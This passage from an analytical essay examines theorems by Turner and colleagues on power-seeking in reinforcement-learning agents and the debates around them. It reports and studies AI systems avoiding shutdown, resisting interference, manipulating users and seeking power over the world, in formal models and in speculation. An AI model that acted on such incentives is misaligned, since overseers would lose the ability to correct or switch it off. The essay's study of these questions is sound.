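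Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply to this choice of road because the villages lie beyond both roads. The theorems connect POWER to optimality most clearly at what Turner and colleagues describe as a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes with no way back. If the outcomes on one side contain a copy of those on the other, the action leading to the larger side tends to be average-optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible, but they don't estimate how common.

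### What the assumptions do

The theorems require a finite environment because their proofs rely on counting reward functions. In a finite orbit, if each reward function on one side can be paired with a different one on the other, the second side is at least as large. This inference fails for infinite sets. For example, the even numbers can be paired one-to-one with all the whole numbers, although they seem to be only half of them. Applying the theorems to a robot whose position can vary continuously therefore requires either a coarser description or a different way of measuring "most".

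The agent must also observe the whole state. Suppose that two doors beyond *wait* lead to the chocolate and the hug, but the agent can't tell which is which and the arrangement changes at random. Waiting then gives the agent one of the two at random. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the probability that waiting is optimal falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Options help an agent only if it can tell them apart, and a robot in a real building sees only part of the building.

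The theorem requires an exact symmetry, which chance can break. Suppose that an agent choosing between the chocolate and the hug gets the wrong one a tenth of the time. Candy is still certain, but neither the chocolate nor the hug is, so the theorem doesn't apply. With uniform rewards the effect is small, and waiting is still optimal for about 63 per cent of reward functions. But the result can reverse within a single orbit. If a reward function gives 10 to four of the five states and 0 to the remaining one, then in the long run candy is better in two of its five reshuffled versions and waiting in only one, because choosing candy carries no risk of error. Even a very small chance of error produces this reversal, so the guarantee for every orbit can fail while waiting remains optimal for most reward functions overall.

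Chance doesn't always destroy the symmetry. If the candy came from a machine that picks one of two flavours at random each time, and the chocolate from a second machine of the same kind, exchanging the flavours in pairs would still work. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the condition hard to meet, and leave environments with almost the right symmetry to future work. Turner has since sketched an argument that such environments should almost obey the theorems, because under uniform rewards a slight change in the available outcomes should change optimality probabilities only slightly. The 63 per cent in the example fits that argument, but the failing orbit shows that the theorem's conclusion, as stated, doesn't hold there.

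Rewards depend on states, and the reshuffling may move any reward to any state. But engineers usually compute rewards from a few features of the situation. A designer who rewards sweetness can't give 10 to the candy and the hug but 0 to the chocolate, yet the orbit includes that version. Turner listed this as a limit of the theorems, since some of the power-seeking versions may be impossible to express in practice. Rewards could also depend on actions, or on an agent's whole history. Turner sketched a way to convert rewards on actions into rewards on the states of a modified environment, but the conversion can change how many outcomes lie on each side.

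The theorems also assume exactly optimal policies. If the rewards are 10, 9.99 and 9.98 instead of 10, 5 and 0, waiting is still optimal in four of the six arrangements, but an agent that only has to come within one per cent of the best possible average may take the candy in all six. Turner extended the results to policies that fall slightly short of optimal, but warned that the permissible shortfall might be extremely small. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later pointed out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and replaced the optimality assumption with a different one.

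Setting γ to 1 also has a drawback. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward loses nothing by wasting a million steps first, whereas any agent with γ below 1 loses something. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment, because at any fixed γ below 1, an agent may find a sufficiently distant set of options not worth reaching.

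### The dispute over which environments qualify

Turner has said that a randomly generated environment is unlikely to have the required symmetries, but that most environments people think about seem to have them. In an exchange on an online forum, one critic argued that the paper hadn't supported the second claim. The critic wanted a reasonably simple description of the environments the theorems cover, and a reason to care about those environments. By the critic's count, readers had to work through about 19 definitions to understand the conditions.

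The critic's main example was a car on a one-way street. The car can stop permanently at any of five places or drive on to the next, and the last place represents shutdown. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the first place has a POWER of 5/6, the second 4/5, the third 3/4, the fourth 2/3 and the last 1/2, so seeking POWER means staying put. Yet at the first place, driving on is optimal for four-fifths of reward functions, because the best place to stop is probably further along. It is also optimal for most reward functions at the second and third places. A far-sighted agent loses much POWER only by taking irreversible steps, so an agent that always sought POWER would often avoid committing itself to anything, while most goals eventually require commitment.

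Turner replied that the example confirmed the theorems. The first four resting places form the larger set, and most reward functions make it optimal to stop at one of them and never reach the last. The critic accepted that but asked which condition the street violated, since optimal policies in it don't seek POWER at each step. Turner answered that the places reachable by driving on are also reachable after staying put for a while, so the two actions don't lead to separate outcomes. Turner conceded that the draft hadn't stated this principle and needed to.

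I think the critic had the better of this part of the argument, at least as far as the draft went.

The published paper includes the fork in the road and the detour example, and both limit the claim as the critic asked. Shutdown remains the clearest case, because an agent that is off can't reach the outcomes available to one that is still running, so the two sets of outcomes are separate by definition. Turner compared questioning the results' usefulness to asking why somebody had bought a hammer that they now used regularly. That is a reason for Turner to keep using the theorems, but it doesn't show how many real environments they cover.

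The two also disagreed about a robot in a room with a vase. The draft suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, since an intact vase leaves the robot more options, including breaking it later. The critic replied that swapping "broken" with "intact" throughout turns every reward function that favours preserving the vase into one that favours breaking it, so neither group can be larger. Turner accepted that this might hold for whether the vase eventually breaks and restated the claim as one about breaking it *immediately*, which is also the word in the final text. The critic thought the same swap refuted that version too.

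The critic is right about the simplest model of the room. If the robot can only leave the vase alone or break it, and nothing else ever changes, then half of all reward functions favour each action, and under those that favour breaking it, the robot does so immediately. For most reward functions to favour waiting, the model needs something more, such as other things the robot could do with an intact vase. Turner noted elsewhere that the example might narrowly fail the formal conditions, and that letting the robot move the vase without destroying it would probably fix this.

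A more basic objection was that the theorems depend on how someone chooses to define the states. If someone described Pac-Man's death as an enormous number of different states that merely look alike, dying would offer more outcomes than surviving. Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on such subjective choices, but later rejected the idea. An agent receives certain inputs, such as the pixels of the game screen, and sends certain outputs, such as joystick moves. Once engineers have fixed both, the rules of the game determine the states and transitions. Whether a system distinguishes a vast number of deaths is then a factual question, and an ordinary Pac-Man player does not. Turner accepted that if a system did distinguish them, its optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once.

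Another participant replied that this only moves the choice to an earlier stage, since engineers can give an agent many different sets of inputs and outputs for the same task. Turner agreed that no set is uniquely correct. Predicting what optimal policies will do requires estimating which designs people will build and which rewards they will use with each. Turner thought it plausible that the design would make little difference in practice, but didn't claim to have shown it.

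In the critic's example, the state includes a complete record of the agent's past actions. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, and if the agent always has the same number of actions available, the possible futures branch equally from every state. Under uniform rewards, every state has the same POWER. The candy environment shows the same effect on a small scale if the agent presses one of two buttons after taking the candy. Neither button does anything, but the state records which one was pressed. *Candy, left button* and *candy, right button* are now separate final states, so taking the candy leads to two outcomes, as waiting does. Waiting no longer has an advantage, although nothing a person would care about has changed.

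The critic's more realistic version was a sales chatbot whose state contains everything it has written, including messages sent after the customer closes the window. Here no action gives the chatbot more options than another, so the theorems predict no tendency to seek power. Yet a sufficiently capable chatbot rewarded for sales might still do best by manipulating the customer, breaking into computers and preventing anyone from interfering. The critic took this to suggest that the formal results fail to capture part of the informal thesis.

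Turner agreed that POWER is constant in this model and said that the model has no instrumental convergence either. Nothing that happens in the world can reduce the chatbot's ability to produce text, so it has no reason to protect that ability, and for every reward function that favours one message, another favours a different one. If the designers' model included the possibility of switching the chatbot off, the branches would no longer be equal and the theorems could apply. Turner added that the goals people actually give to systems are far more structured than random preferences over records of actions, so one should still expect instrumental convergence in practice. For much the same reason, the critic wanted to weight reward functions by how simple they are to describe. Both were then relying on a judgement about which goals are likely, which the equal count over an orbit doesn't provide.

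## Replacing optimality with retargetability

The theorems on optimal policies describe agents that always find the best course of action, which no practical training method guarantees. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) keeps the counting argument but drops the assumption of optimality. The earlier proofs relied on the fact that swapping the rewards of two outcomes can change which one an optimal agent brings about. Many decision-making procedures that are far from optimal also respond to such swaps, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

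Their main theorem concerns any procedure that takes an adjustable setting and ends up, with certain probabilities, in one group of outcomes or another. The procedure may plan, learn or choose at random. States don't appear in the theorem, so it also doesn't require a finite environment or an agent that sees the whole state.

### The definitions and the theorem

Suppose Pac-Man can either be killed by a nearby ghost or escape and finish the game at a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only the death outcome, and B the set containing the two fruit outcomes. Let θ be the procedure's setting, here a utility function that assigns each outcome a number, and let Θ be the set of all settings under consideration. f(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure ends in A when its setting is θ. A setting favours B if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ), and favours A if the inequality is reversed.

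A procedure is **simply retargetable** from A to B (definition 3.3) if one fixed reshuffling φ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

This is enough to show that in every orbit, at least as many settings favour B as favour A. To get a stronger ratio, Turner and Tadepalli define **n-fold retargetability** (definition 3.5), which requires n reshufflings φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit. They must meet three conditions for every setting in the orbit that favours A:

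1. Each reshuffling turns it into a setting that favours B.
2. The new settings all belong to Θ.
3. Two different reshufflings never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, every orbit satisfies

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A)

To prove this, suppose that k settings in an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives k different settings, because φ₁ is invertible. By the first two conditions, these new settings belong to Θ and favour B. Each of the other permutations, φ₂ to φₙ, also gives k settings that favour B. By the third condition, these n groups don't overlap, so at least n × k settings favour B.

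In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 for a maximiser, as it was for the candy, because swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent survive.

The ratio depends on the third condition, which is easy to overlook. In an example from the paper's appendix, three arrangements favour death and three favour fruit, and swapping any two values turns an arrangement from one group into an arrangement from the other. Each arrangement that favours death therefore has two partners that favour fruit, but the death-favouring arrangements share these partners, so the ratio is only one to one.

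"Most" in this sense also doesn't behave like an ordinary ranking, as a reader of the paper later pointed out. Suppose that a procedure has three possible settings and chooses among three outcomes with these probabilities:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Outcome Y | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Outcome Z | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y under two of the three settings, Y is more likely than Z under two, and Z is more likely than X under two. So it isn't safe to chain the theorem's conclusions. Even if most settings favour more resources over survival alone, and survival over shutdown, most may not favour more resources over shutdown.

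### Which procedures qualify

Turner and Tadepalli worked through several ways of choosing among the three Pac-Man outcomes. The table gives the results for the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. The Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes picks a worse one. The satisficer picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3.

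| Procedure | Favour fruit | Favour death | Tie | Average chance of fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Minimise utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann chooser | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always die ("stubborn") | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The satisficer has a tie whenever death is worth 10 or 5, because death and one fruit are then both acceptable. The theorem still holds, since no arrangement favours death. The paper's caption gives the share of arrangements that favour fruit as two-thirds for the satisficer as well, but the figures above the caption give one-third.

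All the procedures except the stubborn one have the same average in the last column. They choose between outcomes using only the outcomes' utilities, so over a whole orbit each outcome gets an equal share of the probability, and two of the three outcomes are fruit. The tendency to survive therefore depends on how many outcomes require survival, not on how well the agent chooses. Even an agent that always seeks the worst outcome usually has to stay alive to reach it.

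Turner and Tadepalli proved this for every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that B contains n copies of A in the sense of the earlier theorems. Mixtures of such procedures have the same tendency, as in an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or to satisfice.

This result matters for proposals to make AI safer by having it optimise less, for example by asking for at least 100 paperclips instead of as many as possible. Turner objects that if most of the outcomes with 100 paperclips can be reached only by first gaining power, an agent that picks among them at random will probably gain power. But this objection depends on the agent picking at random. The theorem doesn't cover a satisficer that takes the easiest acceptable plan, because that agent treats plans differently for reasons other than their utility.

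The same applies to quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options, weighted by a chosen base distribution. The proof covers only a uniform base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it extends to any distribution that makes every option in B at least as likely as every option in A. Someone who wanted a safe quantiliser would instead choose a distribution that makes ordinary, harmless behaviour much more likely than seizing power.

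Picking an outcome at random is also different from acting at random. A Pac-Man player who moves the joystick randomly will soon lose to a ghost. Reaching a randomly chosen final screen, out of thousands, requires being good at the game. All the procedures in the table are assumed to have this skill.

The stubborn procedure fails the definition because it dies whatever its utilities are. A procedure that always survived would pass, because the definition requires only that every setting leading to A can be redirected to B, and this procedure has no settings that lead to A. The name "retargetable" is therefore a little misleading, since a procedure that ignores its utilities can meet the definition.

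The only learning procedure in the paper with a full proof is a simple bandit learner. It has 100 trials and five actions, each with a fixed reward. On most trials it takes the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability ε it tries another at random. Afterwards it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. One try reveals an action's exact reward, so the learner ends with the best action if it has ever tried it. The chance that it never does is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent if ε is 0.1. Swapping the first action's reward with that of any other changes the learner's final choice accordingly, so the learner is 4-fold retargetable from the first action to the other four. This result is about training, but it remains close to the older theorems because it holds as a consequence of the learner almost always finding the optimal action.

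### Montezuma's Revenge

For a larger example, Turner and Tadepalli analysed *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys and other items. Rewards are so rare that learning algorithms struggled with it for years. The player starts in a room that contains a key and can leave only by using it. Turner and Tadepalli asked whether a trained agent will leave that room. Leaving counts as seeking power because it gives access to many more outcomes. They answered the question by argument, without training any agents.

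The paper begins with an agent that acts for 1,000 steps and maximises the reward of the final screen. A reward function may assign any number to any screen. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are more rooms, more scores and more combinations of items. If the screens that require leaving the first room outnumber the others by n to 1, the agent leaves under at least n out of every n + 1 reward functions in each orbit, apart from ties. The paper doesn't estimate n, but it is clearly very large.

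Nobody trains agents with a separate reward for every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also considered a reward that adds up fixed values for the items the agent holds at the end. This reward function has four adjustable values, one for each kind of item. The agent can finish with a key or nothing if it stays in the room, and with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet if it leaves. There are now three useful swaps, so the guarantee drops from n-to-1 to 3-to-1. The new ratio is only a lower bound, but the very large one depended on reward functions that, as Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, would look like random noise to a person. The item-based reward is also easier to learn from, because it varies with visible features of the game.

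Turner and Tadepalli next replace the perfect maximiser with real training algorithms. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method from 2015, scored zero on this game in published experiments, from which they infer that it never obtained even the first key. If so, changing the value of a key or a sword would not affect its training, because it never receives either reward. Swapping reward values therefore could not redirect DQN out of the room, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to leave.

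Turner and Tadepalli argue that an algorithm that can explore three further rooms is more retargetable. They reason that if it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it go and get the sword. (Their list of what the agent can hold after exploring those rooms also includes a sword and a key together. Holding both is better than holding only a key whenever both have positive values, so an algorithm that always got the best collection within its reach would leave the first room without any swap.) They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that returns to promising places it has already found and explores from there, to be even more retargetable.

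### The extrapolation to advanced training

Suppose that engineers reward an agent for staying at the starting point, and it learns to stay. If they move that reward to the end of the game, an algorithm that explores poorly will fail to learn anything useful, while one that explores well will learn to win. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are often better because engineers can redirect them to a wider range of outcomes. For example, a method that could only train robots to clean rooms would be less useful than one that could train them for any task.

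They then speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals represented inside its network, and that different reward settings would produce different goals. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would reinforce different activities and so change that person's priorities. If this is right, they write, their theory predicts that advanced reinforcement learning will produce policies that tend to seek power "for most settings of the reward function". On this account, the agents of 2022 were safe only because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

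Turner and Tadepalli label these steps as speculation when they introduce them, but they are less guarded in the conclusion, where they write that, according to their theory, agents from sufficiently advanced training "will tend to seek power over the world". Theorem 3.6 doesn't establish this, because it assumes retargetability. Someone would still have to show that advanced training is retargetable in the required way, from outcomes that don't require power to outcomes that do.

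The theorem's conclusion depends on which setting is reshuffled. Suppose that the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless the first move is down. If the decision procedure scores the five immediate moves and takes the best, most ways of reshuffling the scores lead the player to move in another direction and die. If it scores final outcomes instead, most lead the player to move down and live. Turner and Tadepalli point out this contrast, and they describe retargetability over actions alone as less worrying but also less useful in practice. Imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrations, has no reward function to reshuffle, and Turner has suggested that it may avoid the tendency to seek power.

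The tendency is also a pattern across settings. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the paper as showing that a broad class of decision-makers "tend to seek power", which readers could easily mistake for a claim about how any one of them usually behaves. In training, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. A company that trains a system on one reward function gets only the outcome for that setting. To conclude that the system will probably seek power, one must also assume that its setting is like a random draw from the orbit.

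The second condition of n-fold retargetability requires every reshuffled setting to belong to Θ. If Θ includes only reward functions that engineers might use, the condition can fail. For example, if engineers always make the key the most valuable item, swapping the key's value with the sword's produces a reward function outside Θ, and the argument for leaving the room no longer applies.

Turner accepts that the conclusion wouldn't follow if we knew enough about the objective. His deliberately artificial example is a reward that drops to zero whenever a certain green pixel appears, in a world where the pixel appears exactly when the agent has sought power. But he thinks relying on such knowledge is risky, because much of the difficulty of alignment comes from not knowing what an objective will lead to. This is a good reason to be cautious about any particular reward function, but it doesn't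 show that all the reshuffled versions are equally likely.

The theorem also requires the outcome of training to change with the swap. In an earlier draft of these results, Turner wrote that it is sufficient for training to reach the new outcome after the swap at least as often as it reached the old one before. Engineers could test this in a simulator by rewarding a robot for moving along one axis, then along another, and comparing what it learns.

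The condition is demanding for outcomes that require power, because these will often be hard to learn. Moving the reward from staying put to winning the game, for example, often doesn't produce an agent that wins, because winning is harder to learn. Better exploration narrows this gap, and Turner and Tadepalli are right that a method strong enough to succeed at both would meet the condition. But they prove this only for the bandit learner, where every action is equally easy to try. A large network's initial weights or earlier training may also favour some behaviour whatever the reward. In the paper's *Montezuma's Revenge* example, training tends to produce agents that stay in the first room if every item is worth nothing, and reshuffling the four item values has no effect because they are all zero. Turner and Tadepalli exclude that reward function from their analysis.

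The speculation about internal goals has the same gap. For it to hold, swapping the rewards of a harmless outcome and one that requires power would have to change the network's goals in the corresponding way, not just instil different goals. The analogy with a person's reward circuitry gives little reason to expect such an exact match.

### Reshuffling learned goals instead of rewards

Theorem 3.6 can avoid part of this problem if the setting is the agent's learned goal rather than its training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) took this approach in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function, and ask which goals are compatible with its behaviour in training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin"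 and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour in training, and they lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

If the states that an agent never visited in training are cut off from the familiar ones, their rewards can't affect whether a goal fits its training behaviour. So Krakovna and Kramar reshuffle only those rewards, which keeps every new goal within the compatible set and satisfies the second condition. They then place the agent in an unfamiliar state where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it can revisit indefinitely. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and a revisitable state makes it optimal to continue. With n revisitable states, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

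The proof assumes that shutdown gives its reward only once, while the other states can give theirs repeatedly. In the robot's building described earlier, Off gave its reward at every step forever. If the discount rate γ is 0.9 and the agent can settle in a neighbouring state, that state's reward counts ten times over. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large, so this assumption favours staying on before any counting begins. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. A goal that gave a negative reward for every further step could make shutdown preferable, and swapping rewards wouldn't necessarily change that.

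Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among several simplifications. The others are that the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, the environment is finite, γ is high, and the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They also assume that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal, which reintroduces the optimality that Turner and Tadepalli had removed. Turner objected that assuming a random choice of goal makes the result inapplicable to the networks he cares about, such as language models. Krakovna agreed that this assumption was strong and might not hold, but replied that the result was meant for standard reinforcement learning, though some version of it might hold for language models after fine-tuning.

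## How the author's view of the theorems changed

Turner objected to Krakovna and Kramar that training does not pick a goal at random, and he came to have a similar objection to his own papers. He gave up different parts of his position at different times, so a quotation from any one year can misrepresent what he thinks of the theorems.

### What the theorems were meant to explain

In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Turner described how the work began. He had earlier developed attainable utility preservation, a method that gives an agent a task but penalises it for changing how well it could pursue other, randomly generated goals. In one test environment, the agent could push a box irreversibly into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it, and the penalty favoured the longer path. Turner didn't know why the ability to pursue random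 goals should be related to the kinds of damage people care about. He worked through small Markov decision processes (MDPs) to find out, and realised that the answer would also bear on instrumental convergence.

Turner also wanted to know why a badly chosen objective might kill everyone. According to Goodhart's law, optimising a stand-in for what you want tends to give you less of what you want. That explains why the results would be disappointing, but not why they would be fatal. Turner saw power-seeking as a large part of the missing explanation.

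In his online introduction to the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he claimed that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. The introduction begins with agents that maximise a utility function, such as the number of paperclips or of blue pixels on a webcam, then averages over reward functions "which we might give an agent". This shift is justified if the agent pursues whatever reward its designers give it, but the introduction doesn't argue for that assumption.

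Turner and colleagues were more careful in the 2021 paper. They wrote that their results did not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, although one draft suggested that optimal policies for real-world environments tend to do so.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

The AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged this approach in an online exchange with Turner, after the first theorems of 2019 and before Turner had results about imperfect agents. Those results were still unpublished in September 2021.

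Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. If engineers started with a highly intelligent planner that had no goals and trained it on a random reward function, it probably would acquire such goals. But a network with random initial weights would probably get stuck early in training and never represent goals. Ngo thought that people had the first case in mind too often. Engineers also control the rewards during training, so they might produce intelligent agents that lack the traits needed for large-scale ambition.

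Turner agreed that the path of training matters and said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo then argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was a mistake. He said the optimal policy for a human being, judged by reproductive success, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person with it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. In his view, studying that arrangement would not help anyone understand how humans actually behave.

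Turner gave two reasons for studying optimal policies. First, engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so anyone who thinks a design is safe in practice but unsafe at the optimum should have a good explanation of why. Second, the theory is easier for optimal behaviour than for nearly optimal behaviour, so he thought it was a sensible place to start.

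The first answer was weak, as Turner partly admitted in a footnote. The convergence proofs he had in mind cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for every state, and nobody uses those for serious tasks. Ngo added that almost none of the non-trivial results carry over to neural networks, which must estimate values for states they have never seen. So almost no interesting agent has been proven to converge to the optimal policy. It is also possible to predict some of what a trained agent will do without first understanding the optimal policy. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the strategy game StarCraft, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

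Turner compared his method to a physicist's spherical cow, arguing that someone who starts with a sphere and then asks which differences from a real cow are worth modelling does better than someone who refuses to think about spheres. The dispute centres on Ngo's reply that a simplified model may be useful or misleading, and that its simplicity doesn't settle which. Ngo thinks an optimal tabular policy is more like a cheat sheet, with the right answer already entered for every situation, than an idealised form of skill, and that it resembles skill only in very simple cases.

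Ngo made the same complaint about two other idealisations. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, searches by brute force, which Ngo considered different from intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead is an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Ngo wrote that few people in AI safety would draw conclusions about intelligence from Blockhead, yet they relied on abstractions just as remote from real systems. Turner had been able to make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite weight, so the model that seemed to show it rolling downhill actually implied that it would swallow the hill.

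Turner then gave a better argument, that people may be able to say what a very capable agent won't do without knowing its policy. For example, anybody can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even without knowing how he will open the game. Turner accepted that this argument has limits. If some convoluted series of actions would make an agent godlike and let it outlive the universe, carrying it out would be optimal for nearly every goal, but that gives no reason to expect a real agent to find it. Avoiding shutdown is different, because even we can see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, and a superintelligent agent could see it too.

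This argument deals with much of the complaint about optimality, since it requires only that the agent notice an obvious improvement. But the prediction about Kasparov also depends on knowing that he wants to win, just as the prediction about shutdown depends on knowing that the trained agent wants what its reward function rewards.

Ngo's last points were about that assumption. Instrumental convergence concerns how a system pursues its learned goals after training, and the goals networks tend to learn may be very unlike the reward functions engineers could write down. Ngo imagined a case where networks readily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to choose actions by their consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then do well without developing instrumental goals. Ngo expected Turner to object that rule-followers would not be optimal, and replied in advance that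 this objection would only reintroduce the disputed abstraction.

Turner said the difference between learned goals and reward functions was important. He concluded that the theorems help to show what a superintelligent agent won't do, assuming it pursues the reward it was trained on. He remained very sceptical that studying the idealised case could make anyone reason worse about real cases.

He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies and that he himself had been very wrong to disagree. He wrote that he had thought about the exchange several times since, and that failing to listen was a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

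Turner conceded a little more in the note than he needed to. His idealized model was a useful starting point, because he and Tadepalli later removed the assumption of optimality and kept the counting result, much as he had said was possible. The assumed link between the reward function and the agent's goal was harder to remove.

### The limits Turner stated in 2021

In the AXRP interview, Turner was already saying that the first paper alone shouldn't significantly change people's views about real-world AI risk, because it deals with optimal policies and with agents that see the whole state of their environment. He called optimal policies "pretty unrealistic in real world settings" and said that forthcoming results would not rely on them.

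Filan asked whether the theorems had changed anyone's mind. Turner thought that a handful of people had noticeably changed their views, though none had gone from disbelief to certainty. Some people who already believed that agents seek power objected when they learned that the theorems had exceptions, and became suspicious of the model. Turner said he cared less about persuading people than about knowing exactly which steps led to power-seeking, so that designers could find the best one to interrupt.

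Turner's own candidate was the step at which an agent judges outcomes. An approval-directed agent instead picks the action it predicts a person would approve of most, and Turner said that without further assumptions, instrumental convergence doesn't arise when an agent grades actions this way. Filan doubted that the difference was real, because people tend to approve of actions that help them get what they want, so the agent would still be judging outcomes indirectly. Turner replied that people don't recognise many power-seeking plans as good, but he acknowledged that he hadn't made the full case.

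Filan also raised an example in which assuming optimality hides power-seeking. A system with the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible seems to have a reason to acquire computers, but the optimal policy is to write down the correct digits, which requires no computers. Turner blamed optimality less than the formalism, which can't represent an agent that thinks about its own thinking. Either way, the example complicates the usual criticism of the first paper, because it shows that an unrealistic assumption can make a model understate power-seeking as well as overstate it.

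Near the end, Turner tried to give the best case for Yann LeCun's side of the 2019 debate. In this version, developers might get fairly general agents by training them on many tasks that require cooperation. The agents might learn a strong drive to cooperate, along with narrow goals that work more like a thermostat's response to temperature than a plan for the whole world. Turner didn't find this very convincing, though he thought it was better than LeCun's own argument. These agents resemble Ngo's hypothetical rule-followers. In both cases, the theorems don't apply, however capable the agent is, because training gives it a kind of goal that the theorems don't cover.

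### Whether the work had been worth doing

In a 2022 retrospective on his PhD, Turner wrote that he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. Victoria Krakovna agreed that impact measures, a family of methods that includes attainable utility preservation, were not very useful for alignment, and she had also stopped working on them. But she thought a better understanding of power-seeking was useful, and asked why he regretted that work.

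Turner answered by imagining someone in the future saying that AI alignment might never have been solved if he hadn't cleared up the confusion about power-seeking. He found that implausible. He added that such a test can make almost any line of research look small, but he thought it fair here. He was judging how much the work mattered, and he still called it more useful than nothing.

Krakovna did find the imagined history plausible. Researchers might build on the formal definitions to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek only safe kinds of it. She had also already often referred colleagues at DeepMind, especially those who worked on reinforcement learning, to the first paper when explaining instrumental convergence. For that audience, a formal paper from a leading machine learning conference was a much better reference than Omohundro's essay.

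Her paper with Kramar, which reshuffles learned goals instead of rewards, is an example of the first use. The second use is riskier. A theorem about optimal policies can persuade a sceptical engineer to take instrumental convergence seriously, but it can also leave them mistakenly believing that somebody has proved something about trained networks. Turner soon came to regard this misunderstanding as a real harm.

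### The warnings about reward

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim at reward. He and Tadepalli make this point in a footnote to the October 2022 version of the second paper. They write that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely, as though it reasonably described a trained agent's goals. They explain that reward supplies the updates that change the network during training, which doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations. The footnote qualifies much of the paper's text, including the abstract, which opens with the possibility that agents seek power "in service of the objectives we specify for them".

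Turner was openly ambivalent when he announced the second paper, which NeurIPS had accepted in 2022. He wrote that the first paper very strongly treats reward as the agent's target, and that the second does so less, partly because it discusses learned policies and partly because of his edits. He had also added disclaimers to the first paper, which he thought made it at least passable on this point. Whenever he had imagined sharing the second paper, he had worried that it would worsen the common confusion about utility maximisation.

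He shared the second paper anyway because he thought that, unlike the first, it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. He recommended it over the first for explaining the danger to machine learning researchers in general. By then he was more excited about shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent many motivations that become active in different situations, instead of a single goal. He was still proud of the first paper and approved of its alarming tone.

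On 16 May 2023 Turner put a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that he expected it to damage the intuitions of readers who had not first absorbed his essay on reward.

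The page also has an older note, dated 21 July 2021, in which the author reports that the theorems no longer require independent rewards. That change made the mathematics more general but kept the same view of reward. In the 2023 note, the author still accepts the mathematics but rejects that view.

In the 2023 note, Turner directed readers to the second paper, which he said "moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically". He didn't dismiss the whole line of work, so anyone who quotes "practically irrelevant" against both papers is going beyond what he said in May 2023.

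### The memo of March 2024

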